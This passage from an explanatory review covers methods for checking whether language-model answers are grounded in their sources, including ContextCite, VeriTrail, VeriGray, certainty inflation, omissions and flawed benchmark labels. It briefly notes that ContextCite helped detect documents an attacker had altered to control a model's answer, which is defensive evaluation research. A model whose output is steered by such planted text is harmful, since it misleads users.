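The amount of evidence alone did no better than chance, even when weighted by reputation. Zhang and colleagues explain that popular misconceptions also attract a lot of evidence. On 50 questions about recent events, the amount of evidence did even worse and consistency did much better, but only three of those answers were hallucinated, too few for a firm conclusion.

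The result reflects this way of counting more than source quality in general. The program checks whether a page contains the claim's keywords, not whether it supports the claim. A government page explaining that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon would contain "Great", "Wall", "China" and "Moon", so the program would count it as strong evidence for the myth. An entailment check on each page might do better.

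The formula also adds up evidence across claims without dividing by the number of claims, so longer answers tend to score higher. Answers about established knowledge scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.64 for answers about recent events. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the measure tracks how settled a topic is. But the answers about established knowledge were also longer, averaging 98 words compared with 54, so length may explain some of the difference.

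A separate experiment suggests that readers would rely on such a measure if they saw it. Zhang and colleagues asked 81 people to rate short texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Without any indicator, readers rated fabricated texts 6.28 on average and true ones 5.78. With an indicator of how many claims had been verified, the averages were 3.93 and 8.08. However, the researchers set the indicator by hand so that it was always right, so these results show how useful a perfect indicator could be. The size of the effect also suggests how much a wrong indicator might mislead readers.

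### Citing a passage after answering from memory

A citation can be correct even if the model never used the cited passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-rationalization" for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that seems to support the answer.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model that already knows the answer may write "Berlin" and cite a document that confirms it. A model that learned the answer from the document would produce the same text. The first model might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife only because it contains the word "Berlin".

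Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. ALCE tests for support but not for a causal effect.

To look for post-rationalization, the researchers used Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The researchers took a phrase from an answer that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a different document without any supporting context. They then ran the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered document for the same phrase.

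When they added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases, compared with 57% for documents it had considered relevant but not cited and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. A bare phrase is not evidence, so these citations suggest that the model was often matching words.

The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited. The paper's abstract wrongly describes it as the share of the model's ordinary citations that were post-rationalized. The test does not establish that the answers came from memory, because the passage that originally supported the phrase could still be in the prompt. The model might have taken the answer from that passage and then added a careless citation. Wallat and colleagues describe the test as preliminary, and it covers only one model.

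ALCE is a clearer case, because Gao and colleagues knew that some answers came from the model's memory. They had ChatGPT answer factual questions without any documents, and a program then attached the best-matching Wikipedia passage to each sentence. These answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, almost as many as the 40.4% in answers written from retrieved passages. But citation recall was only 26.7% for the answers from memory, compared with 73.6% for those written from passages.

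In that experiment, an evaluator would have seen from the poor citations that something was wrong. That may change as search improves. A better search program could find supporting passages for more of the remembered claims, which would raise citation recall even though the model still had not read any of the passages.

### Removing passages to see whether the answer changes

Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence of what a model used. If a passage led the model to write a statement, removing the passage should make that statement less likely. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to score every sentence in a prompt.

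ContextCite keeps the model's answer fixed and removes random sets of sentences from the documents. Each time, it records the probability, *p*, that the model would write the same statement from what remains. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each *v* is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if not. Each *w* is the estimated effect of that sentence, and *b* is a constant. The left side converts a probability into a number that can take any value, which makes a straight-line fit more suitable. The fitting method sets most of the weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences. Removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 runs.

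The claim that the trial had 240 adults can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. If the model writes the claim with probability 0.9 when the trial report's sentence is present and 0.1 when it is absent, the sentence has a weight of about 4.4. If the model has memorised the report, removing the sentence might lower the probability only from 0.9 to 0.88, for a weight of about 0.2.

ContextCite can also explain an error. A search for text supporting the false claim that the trial showed no bleeding risk would find nothing, but ContextCite might give its highest score to the sentence stating that the trial was too small to assess bleeding. That would suggest that the model had misread the sentence. For the remark about disability, every score should be close to zero.

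Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries and two sets of questions, using two small language models. With 32 removals, it matched or beat the alternatives at finding sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. The alternatives included choosing the sentences most similar in meaning to the answer. ContextCite also helped find documents that an attacker had altered to control the model's answer, ranking the attacker's text as the most influential part of the prompt in more than 95% of cases.

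A low weight is harder to interpret than a high one. If a model remembers a fact from training, removing a document that states it changes little, although the model may have used the document the first time. Similarly, if two documents state the same fact, removing only one can have little effect. Removing random sets of sentences helps, because some removals take out both statements of the fact, but the equation assumes that the effects of separate sentences add up.

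ContextCite also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, which a company may not make available. Someone without them could still remove a passage, generate a new answer and compare it with the original. This is less precise, because a model may word its answer differently even when the prompt is the same.

### Tracing a claim through several steps

Many systems write an answer from intermediate text rather than directly from the source. To summarise a book, for example, a model may first summarise short sections, then combine those summaries into longer ones, and finally write a summary of the whole. An error at any step can carry through to the final summary. An evaluator that compares only the final summary with the book may detect the error but cannot show which step introduced it.

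In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) of Microsoft built an evaluator for this problem that represents the process as a graph. Each piece of text is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first was part of the input for the second. The graph starts with the original documents and ends with the final answer.

VeriTrail splits the final answer into claims and traces each one backward through the graph:

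1. It collects the texts that the model used as input for the final answer and numbers their sentences.
2. A language model selects the numbers of sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. The program discards any number that does not exist, so the model cannot invent evidence.
3. A language model judges the claim "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive".
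4. If the claim is supported or inconclusive, the program moves back to the inputs of the texts that contained the evidence. If the claim is not supported, it moves back to the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case it missed something.
5. The process stops when it reaches the original documents or when a set number of verdicts in a row are "not fully supported".

Suppose a system summarises each document about drug X and then writes an answer from the summaries. The summary of the trial report wrongly states that the trial found no bleeding risk, and the answer repeats this. VeriTrail would find support for the claim in the summary but not in the report, so it would locate the error in the step that produced the summary. A developer could then correct that step instead of only rewriting the answer.

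Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. One of the processes they studied produced more than 100,000 intermediate texts. The table compares the main methods, all of which used GPT-4o except Gemini and Bespoke-MiniCheck.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, books | Balanced accuracy, news | Cost per claim, books / news |
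|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one unsupported verdict | 84.6% | 83.0% | $0.90 / $1.22 |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 83.6% | 76.3% | $1.20 / $2.12 |
| Retrieving 15 passages and checking them | 76.5% | 74.0% | $0.12 / $0.04 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 69.0% | 69.4% | not reported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reading the whole source | 60.8% | 57.6% | $0.38 / $3.37 |

The stopping rule determines which errors are more common. In the tests on books, stopping after one unsupported verdict caught 87% of the unsupported claims, but only 44% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Stopping after three unsupported verdicts in a row caught 71%, and 76% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. VeriTrail was expensive with GPT-4o, though still cheaper than human annotators, who cost $1.65 to $2.41 per claim. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cost $0.09 to $0.14 per claim.

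Tracing explains only part of VeriTrail's advantage. Metropolitansky and Larson also tested a version that traced claims but used ordinary similarity search to select evidence, and compared it with the same search without tracing. With 15 retrieved passages, tracing raised balanced accuracy on the news claims from 70.2% to 82.8%. On the books, it raised balanced accuracy by less than 3 points and lowered another measure of accuracy, because the program rejected more grounded claims. VeriTrail's advantage on the books came mainly from using a language model to select the sentences.

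VeriTrail's traces suggest that many errors arise before the last step. Among the unsupported claims it correctly identified, it traced about 32% of the errors to the final step for books and 22% for news. These percentages are rough because no human annotators checked the locations and each version of the program contributed only a few dozen claims.

The results also provide little information about conflicting sources. VeriTrail has an "inconclusive" verdict for ambiguous or conflicting evidence, but the comparison excluded claims that any method judged inconclusive. These made up 4% of the book claims and 8% of the news claims.

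A VeriTrail trace shows how a claim could have come from the source, but it doesn't establish that it did. The arrows record which texts were in the model's prompt, and the selected sentences are those that support or refute the claim. If the model wrote a claim from memory and a summary in its prompt happened to agree, VeriTrail would still produce a complete trail. To establish that the model used the summary, evaluators would need a removal test like ContextCite's.

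### What an evaluator needs access to

Any evaluator that can read the source and the response can get some of this information. The rest requires access to the system that produced the response.

| Information | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Which passage supports or contradicts a claim | The source and the response |
| Whether the sources conflict | The source and the response |
| What kind of document the evidence comes from | The source, preferably with its author, publisher and date |
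| Whether a passage influenced the claim | The ability to run the model again with a changed prompt, and preferably its probabilities |
| Which step introduced an error | The intermediate texts and a record of how they connect |

An evaluator that reads only text could therefore avoid the losses in the first three rows. MiniCheck could return the highest-scoring passage and, if its developers trained it to recognise contradictions, the passage that most strongly contradicts the claim. A retrieval system could pass on a document's text with its publisher's name. The evaluator would still need a rule for using that information, and the results for provenance density suggest that a crude rule may not help.

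The other two rows require cooperation from whoever runs the system. An outside auditor can read the pages that a Google AI Overview cites but cannot remove one from the prompt and run the same system again. Intermediate texts are even easier to lose. The developer must save them when the model writes the answer, because a later run may produce different summaries with different errors.

Removal tests and traces also cannot identify where the model learned a claim that it produced from memory. At most, they can show that nothing in the prompt accounts for the remark that stroke is a leading cause of disability. Kenthapadi and colleagues list citing sources for remembered claims as an open problem. They raise the possibility of including document identifiers in the training data, so that a model could learn to name the document along with the fact.

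## What is lost about how strongly a claim is supported?

Knowing which passage a claim is based on does not tell a reader how well the passage supports it. The passage might state the claim outright, imply it, support only a weaker version, or support it only for readers with additional background knowledge. A yes/no verdict reduces these cases to two labels.

### Cases between grounded and hallucinated

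A news story about the golfer Jack Nicklaus mentions that he was the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and that he collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary of the story states that Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so they would call the claim grounded. Someone who doesn't know this could reasonably call it a hallucination. Rashkin and colleagues' "generic hearer" doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it is unclear whether that hearer would know what the green jacket means.

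Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, use this example to argue for more than two labels. In their benchmark, VeriGray, annotators classify each sentence of a summary with a decision tree, which works roughly as follows:

1. If the sentence states no fact, as in "Would you like to learn more?", its label is "no fact".
2. If the document alone implies the sentence, the sentence is supported. It is "explicitly supported" if every event, relation and state in it has an equivalent in the document, and "implicitly supported" otherwise.
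3. If the document conflicts with the sentence, the label is "contradicting".
4. If the document implies the sentence only in combination with outside knowledge, the label is "out-dependent".
5. Any other sentence is "fabricated".

The claim about the Masters is out-dependent. If D is the document, E is outside knowledge, s is the sentence and ⊨ means "implies", the definition is

D ⊭ s, but (D ∪ E) ⊨ s

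A sentence is "ambiguous" if it has several plausible readings that lead to different labels. One summary states that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document dates the protests to 2007 but gives no date for the move. The sentence is therefore explicitly supported if "in 2007" refers only to the protests, but fabricated if it refers to the move.

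VeriGray contains 412 summaries (2,044 sentences), some written by older models and some by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI annotated them. To label a sentence out-dependent, they had to find a reliable web page that supported it. Five language models then checked most of the other labels, and the annotators reviewed every disagreement.

Across all models, 74% of sentences were supported (61% explicitly and 13% implicitly), about 15% were fabricated or contradicted the source, 9% were out-dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. GPT-5 hallucinated in about 6% of its sentences, but another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. Its hallucination rate on a yes/no benchmark would therefore be about 6% or about 22%, depending on whether the benchmark counts those sentences as hallucinations.

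Ding and colleagues first tested evaluators without the middle classes. GPT-5 did best when it could also search the web pages the annotators had collected, with a balanced accuracy of 83.6%. Bespoke-MiniCheck scored 60.8%. When the prompted language models had to choose among all the classes, they found few of the out-dependent or ambiguous sentences, and usually mistook out-dependent sentences for supported ones. With the web pages, GPT-5 was right more often when it chose "out-dependent", but it did not find more of these sentences.

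The models' "explicitly supported" label was more useful. When GPT-5 had the web pages, it gave this label to more than 60% of sentences, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated. A developer could release these sentences and have a person check the rest.

FaithBench, which supplied VeriGray's documents, already has the middle labels "benign" and "questionable". An addition is benign if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. A case is questionable if people may disagree about its label. Ding and colleagues argue that these definitions are too vague for annotators to apply consistently. In one case, the source described the 46th year of the Booker Prize and a summary called it the 2014 prize. All of FaithBench's annotators marked the sentence as consistent, although a reader would need outside knowledge to work out the year.

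The criticism is fair, at least for "benign", which combines where the support comes from with how the reader reacts to it. Because the label includes logical reasoning, a correct calculation could count as a benign hallucination in FaithBench and as implicitly supported in VeriGray. However, "benign" distinguishes true additions that give helpful background from those that distract, while VeriGray labels both "out-dependent".

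### True additions that judges miss

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four large models from 2024, acting as judges, could find each error in 1,405 summaries and describe it in words. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real.

The errors that judges missed most often were true statements absent from the source. In one example, the source mentions that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary adds the asteroid's name, Ryugu, which is correct but not supported by the source. To test whether the judges' own knowledge caused these misses, human annotators replaced such additions with similar but false ones, such as the wrong city. The judge caught 88.1% of the false additions. The source supported neither the true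 additions nor the false ones, so the judge had apparently been checking truth as well as grounding.

When judge models had to give a yes/no verdict on whether a summary contained any errors before listing them, the average share of errors they found fell from 57% to 42%. The share of reported errors that were real rose from about 64% to 76%.

Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, examined the same problem using artificial additions. Their benchmark, FHSumBench, has 1,336 summaries, split about evenly between those with a true addition, a false addition and no addition. For example, a summary that mentions Belfast might gain the phrase "a city of the United Kingdom" or "a city in America". The judge has to classify each summary as one of the three kinds.

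GPT-4o's F1 score, which here combines accuracy and completeness across the three classes, was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. The best retrieval method raised it only to 0.50. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's errors and found 19 in which it had answered "no hallucination" because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the addition came from the source. Newer models may do better, and real summaries rarely contain such mechanical additions. But in both studies, judges had particular trouble with true additions, so a test that uses only false ones will overstate how well a judge checks grounding.

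Failing to flag information that is true but absent from the source is not always a serious failure. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of documents that explain cancer recommendations to patients, argues against counting every addition as an error, because patients need explanations that the original lacks.

In other settings, the difference matters even when the addition is plausible. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026) describes a summary that listed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease, as a diagnosis. The physicians on the call had mentioned only cirrhosis and an altered mental state. The inference was reasonable, but a doctor receiving the patient would want to know that nobody on the call had made that diagnosis.

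### Stronger wording and broader conclusions

A response can also turn a cautious finding into a confident one. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. One abstract reported that, among women who had had gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The same change occurs in claim 2 of the drug example, where "associated with" becomes "prevents".

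Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can drop the limits on whom a finding covers, as in "parental warmth is protective". It can change the past tense to the present, so a result about one group of participants seems to hold generally. It can also turn a finding into a recommendation.

Only 20% of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table gives the percentage for the summaries.

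| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. The study also compared summaries that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

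These figures probably overstate how often a reader would be misled. Changing "bariatric surgery was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as broadening the conclusion, even though it keeps the cautious phrase "associated with". Peters and Chin-Yee also did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in certainty more directly. GPT-5.4 mini compared each original with a model's rewrite, without being told which was which, and chose the one that expressed the main finding with more certainty. It judged each pair in both orders to reduce bias.

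When five models rewrote scientific findings as news, they changed the certainty of the findings in 44% to 75% of the rewrites. Across the scientific and medical tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models also changed certainty often, with GPT-5.4 doing so 46% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 70%. Unlike most of the models, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it.

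Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. Self-correction loops also rewrite a text several times, so they might strengthen claims that the critique did not cover, but Belem and colleagues did not test them. Instructions to preserve meaning and certainty and to avoid unsupported content reduced changes in the news task from 64% to 42%, on average.

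A grounding evaluator should reject a claim that is stronger than its source, because "associated with" does not imply "prevents". In practice, how hard the change is to detect depends on the wording. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) found that classifiers detected exaggeration fairly easily when the original claim was a correlation. They had the most trouble telling indirect causal claims, such as "may prevent", from direct ones, such as "prevents".

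The evaluator's instructions also affect which changes in certainty it catches. VeriGray's prompt for language models allows a summary to be less certain than the document, but not more certain. This catches exaggeration, but a summary that reduces a firm safety warning to a vague possibility could still pass. A checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) covers certainty explicitly, including whether a summary omits words such as "may" or "suggests". A yes/no question like this can reveal a lost hedge if the evaluator reports the answer separately from its overall verdict.

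Dropping the name of a source can also make a claim sound more certain. VeriGray's annotators treated quotations with a clear source as reliable, so a summary could state their contents as fact. For example, if a news article quoted a company as saying that its drug prevents strokes, a summary could state that the drug prevents strokes without naming the company.

A summary that preserves its source's level of certainty can still overstate a finding if the source overstates it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one language model on papers from one publisher and found that, in some fields, the model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. An evaluator that has only the abstract cannot detect this kind of exaggeration.

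### How serious an error is

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposed grading errors in medical summaries as major if they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% (about 190) contained hallucinations, of which 44% (roughly 84) were major.

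A label such as "fabricated" cannot replace a severity grade, because errors of the same kind can differ in severity. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (2026) applied the same severity grades to 19 hallucinations in a Japanese hospital's discharge summaries. Five of the six fabrications were major, as were five of the 12 errors of context. These numbers are too small to establish which kind is more dangerous.

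Grading severity can also change how models compare. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026) tested five models on questions about orthodontic care. Their hallucination rates differed by up to 27 percentage points, but their rates of clinically consequential errors differed by only 6 points, and no model was clearly better than another. The two measures also ranked the models differently. The test covered advice instead of summaries, and nearly all the consequential errors came from questions with a false premise, so the size of the effect may be different in other settings.

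Few studies of medical summaries make this distinction. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the potential harm to patients. The distinction is hard to make partly because severity depends on how people will use the text. An incorrect dose matters more in a discharge letter than in an article about the drug's history, and an evaluator with only the source and the response may not have enough information to tell the two apart.

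### Omissions

An evaluator that starts from the claims in a response cannot find what the response left out. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compared hospital records written by physicians and by two language models for patients with acute poisoning. The table gives the average number of errors per record.

| Author of the record | Fabrications | Omissions |
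|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.24 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.26 | 1.62 |

The models omitted more than twice as much as the physicians did, but the differences in fabrications were not statistically significant. Evaluators who checked only for invented content would therefore have rated the models about as highly as the physicians.

To find omissions, an evaluator has to start from the source rather than the response, list the source's important points, and check whether the response includes them. Someone must first decide which points are important, because every summary leaves something out. In the study of calls between physicians, the raters criticised summaries for omitting test results and relevant history, but praised them for removing parts of the conversation that the receiving team did not need.

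Evaluators should check for omissions separately from grounding. Peisakhovsky and colleagues instructed judges to look only for unsupported facts in a summary, but the judges often reported missing details as errors anyway. If an evaluator mixes the two checks, a low score could mean either that a response invented something or that it was short.

### Claims 2 to 5 with finer labels

VeriGray's classes separate the claims about drug X better than a yes/no label does, but each class still leaves out something a reader might want to know.

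| Claim | Likely class | What the class leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Drug X prevents strokes. | Explicitly supported by the press release | The release is advertising, and the trial found only an association |
| 3. The stroke rate was a third lower. | Implicitly supported | The difference rests on only a few strokes |
| 4. Stroke is a leading cause of disability. | Out-dependent | The addition is harmless |
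| 5. The trial showed no bleeding risk. | Contradicting or ambiguous | The error could affect treatment |

If the trial report were the only source, Claim 2 would instead be classed as fabricated, or as out-dependent if reliable outside evidence established that the drug prevents strokes.

Claim 3 is arithmetically correct and accurately describes the trial, but a reader may take it as a reliable estimate of what the drug does. If the trial's 240 participants were split into two equal groups, about 7 people in the drug group had a stroke, compared with about 11 in the other group. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

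Claim 5 most naturally means that the trial found the drug safe, which contradicts the report. But it could also mean that the trial did not reveal a bleeding risk, which is true because the trial was too small to assess bleeding. An annotator who noticed both readings would label the claim "ambiguous". That label sounds milder than "contradicting", although a patient who understood the claim in the first way could be seriously harmed.

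If a correction loop deleted claim 5, no label on the remaining claims would reveal the missing warning about bleeding.

### Whether people can agree on finer labels

The main argument for simple labels is that people may not apply finer ones consistently. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent et al., 2025) provides evidence for this. For this extension of TofuEval, an existing benchmark, professional linguists identified ambiguous sentences in summaries of meetings. The final dataset has 770 sentences, of which 131 (17%) are ambiguous, divided into 16 types.

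They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each annotator randomly marked 17% of sentences as ambiguous, they would agree 72% of the time. Actual agreement of 83% would then give a kappa of only about 0.4.

That was roughly the linguists' initial kappa, even though they were only deciding whether a sentence was ambiguous. It rose to about 0.73 after two experts reviewed both linguists' answers and made the final decisions, so two people working without that review would probably agree less.

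Certainty is also hard to label. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was only about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance agreement. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual did. This supports using the model to find patterns across many texts, but gives less reason to trust its judgment of a single sentence.

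Researchers also define "ambiguous" differently. Koupaee and colleagues count some sentences that require implicit reasoning as ambiguous, whereas VeriGray usually classifies these as implicitly supported or out-dependent. This partly explains why 17% of sentences are ambiguous in Koupaee and colleagues' benchmark and fewer than 1% are in VeriGray. An evaluator that behaves the same way on both benchmarks could therefore look too strict on one and too lenient on the other.

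These are good reasons to avoid long lists of vague categories, but a yes/no label does not remove the disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether Nicklaus's green jackets imply six Masters titles will still disagree if their only choices are "grounded" and "hallucinated". When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences from their test, every evaluator matched the human labels more closely. Some of the apparent errors had come from sentences without a single correct label.

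Asking annotators more specific questions may help. They can more easily check whether the document alone implies a claim, and which web page supports it if not, than whether a reader would welcome the added information. VeriGray's annotators recorded their answers to several such questions, and the software rejected final labels that did not match those answers.

Automatic detection of ambiguity is still weak. When Koupaee and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B their list of ambiguity types, it detected ambiguity with a balanced accuracy of 59.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then had several copies of the model debate whether each summary was grounded, with half the copies starting on each side. When the model could read these arguments before judging ambiguity, its accuracy rose to 71.4%.

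## Can the human labels used to test evaluators be trusted?

Researchers usually test an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same responses. The evaluator that agrees with the labels most often ranks first, so an evaluator gets no credit for reporting something the labels leave out.

Suppose annotators label each response about drug X only "grounded" or "ungrounded". One evaluator rejects a response because the claim about bleeding contradicts the trial report, and quotes the relevant line. Another rejects the same response because of the harmless remark about disability. Both are scored as fully correct because the labels don't record why a response is ungrounded.

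Some labels are simplified from more detailed ratings. In SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries of news articles, three experts rated each summary's consistency with its article from 1 to 5. According to *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), the TRUE benchmark counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5. A summary rated 5, 5 and 4 therefore gets the same label as one rated 1 by all three.

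The human labels can also be wrong, so when a metric disagrees with them, as Kulkarni and colleagues often found, the disagreement does not show which is wrong.

### The strict rule and the average

Most benchmarks define a summary as grounded only if every sentence in it is grounded, yet many collect just one human label for the whole summary. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether those labels follow the definition.

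If a grounded sentence scores 1 and an ungrounded one scores 0, a three-sentence summary with one ungrounded sentence has a strict score (the minimum) of 0 and a mean score of 0.67. An annotator who reads it quickly may judge it mostly right and label it "faithful". Zhang and colleagues call this averaging bias. They suggest that annotators rely on an overall impression because checking every sentence against a long source is hard work.

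The benchmarks they studied had no usable human labels for individual sentences, so they had five open language models judge each sentence. For each judge, they calculated every summary's strict and mean scores and measured how closely each score correlated with the human label. If the judge made no mistakes and annotators followed the strict rule, the strict score would match the label perfectly and the mean would do worse. If the mean does at least as well, the labels probably follow some other rule.

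But judges make mistakes, which damage the strict score more than the mean. Suppose a judge gets 10% of sentences wrong and a summary has eight grounded sentences. The chance that all eight pass is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so the strict score wrongly falls to 0 more than half the time. The mean falls only to 0.9 on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated what share of sentences a judge could get wrong before the test became unreliable. The limit was 17.5% for one benchmark and 32.2% for another. For the other two, any error rate below 50% was acceptable.

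The table gives the results, with the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B.

| Benchmark | Summaries or answers | Judges for which the mean did better | Correlation of strict score | Correlation of mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

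Both unanimous results have problems, although they look like the best evidence. HaluEval's builders assumed that the summaries published with news articles were faithful and had ChatGPT write hallucinated versions, so no annotator labeled the summaries. The HaluEval result may show that some of the published summaries contain unsupported sentences, but it cannot show how annotators behave.

AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions, and the program that split them into sentences often produced fragments. The researchers labeled a sample of 61 sentences by hand to estimate the judges' error rates, but they could use only 28. The confidence intervals for three of the five judges extend above the 32.2% limit. For AggreFact-CNN, all five intervals extend above the 17.5% limit, although the paper describes them all as below it. The judges were fairly small, with 4 to 32 billion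 parameters, and stronger ones might give clearer results.

Even if the test rules out the strict rule, it also does not establish that annotators average. People who try to apply the strict rule but miss some errors would probably produce a similar pattern, because they are more likely to notice a problem in a summary that has several. Better instructions might stop annotators from averaging, but they would help less with missed errors.

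However, a small difference between the two correlations does not show that the labels are reliable. Zhang and colleagues simulated annotators who sometimes accepted any summary in which at least half the sentences were grounded. Even when 60% of the AggreFact-CNN labels came from this lenient rule, the correlation for the mean was only 0.03 higher.

### Errors in summaries labeled faithful

Reading the summaries gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues reviewed up to 25 summaries per benchmark that were labeled "faithful" but contained a sentence that all five judges had flagged. They compared each of these sentences with the source.

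| Benchmark | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences that were ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

One summary had Barcelona six points clear in the league, but the article described the team's manager as six games from winning the title. Other confirmed errors were only leftover web text, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news. The invitation has no support in the article but would not mislead anyone.

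The researchers did this review themselves. The annotation page hid the judges' verdicts, but only the flagged sentences needed a label, so a reviewer could tell which ones the judges had rejected.

The researchers also examined claims within single sentences, using two datasets in which people had labeled each sentence of a summary. A language model split each sentence into about five smaller claims, which the same judges checked. The mean score matched the human labels better than the strict score for every judge on both datasets. Of 20 flagged sentences the researchers reviewed, 9 contained a real error. In one of these, a resolution passed with "unanimous support", although the source recorded only that "the ayes have it".

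Such labels can distort a ranking of evaluators. An evaluator that catches the mistake about Barcelona loses a point because annotators labeled the summary faithful, while one that ignores an error in an otherwise good summary gains a point. The second could rank higher because it shares the annotators' leniency, and a model trained on these labels could learn it too.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

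In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels of every kind. They took 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, and had four language models check each claim against its source. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 40% of the claims. Another model then screened the reasoning behind these disagreements, which left 344 claims for people to review.

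Two annotators read the reasoning for each claim and recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything was debatable. If both found it correct and saw nothing debatable, the original label counted as wrong. If both found it incorrect, the model had made the mistake. The remaining claims counted as ambiguous. 117 labels (6.7% of all claims) were wrong and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous.

Incomplete or indirect information in the source accounted for 38% of the ambiguity, vague wording for 30%, and outside knowledge for 20%. One example that depended on outside knowledge requires a reader to know that "Red Devils" and "United" both refer to Manchester United. About 10% of the ambiguity involved numbers, such as whether 1,000 is an acceptable rounding of 1,000.3.

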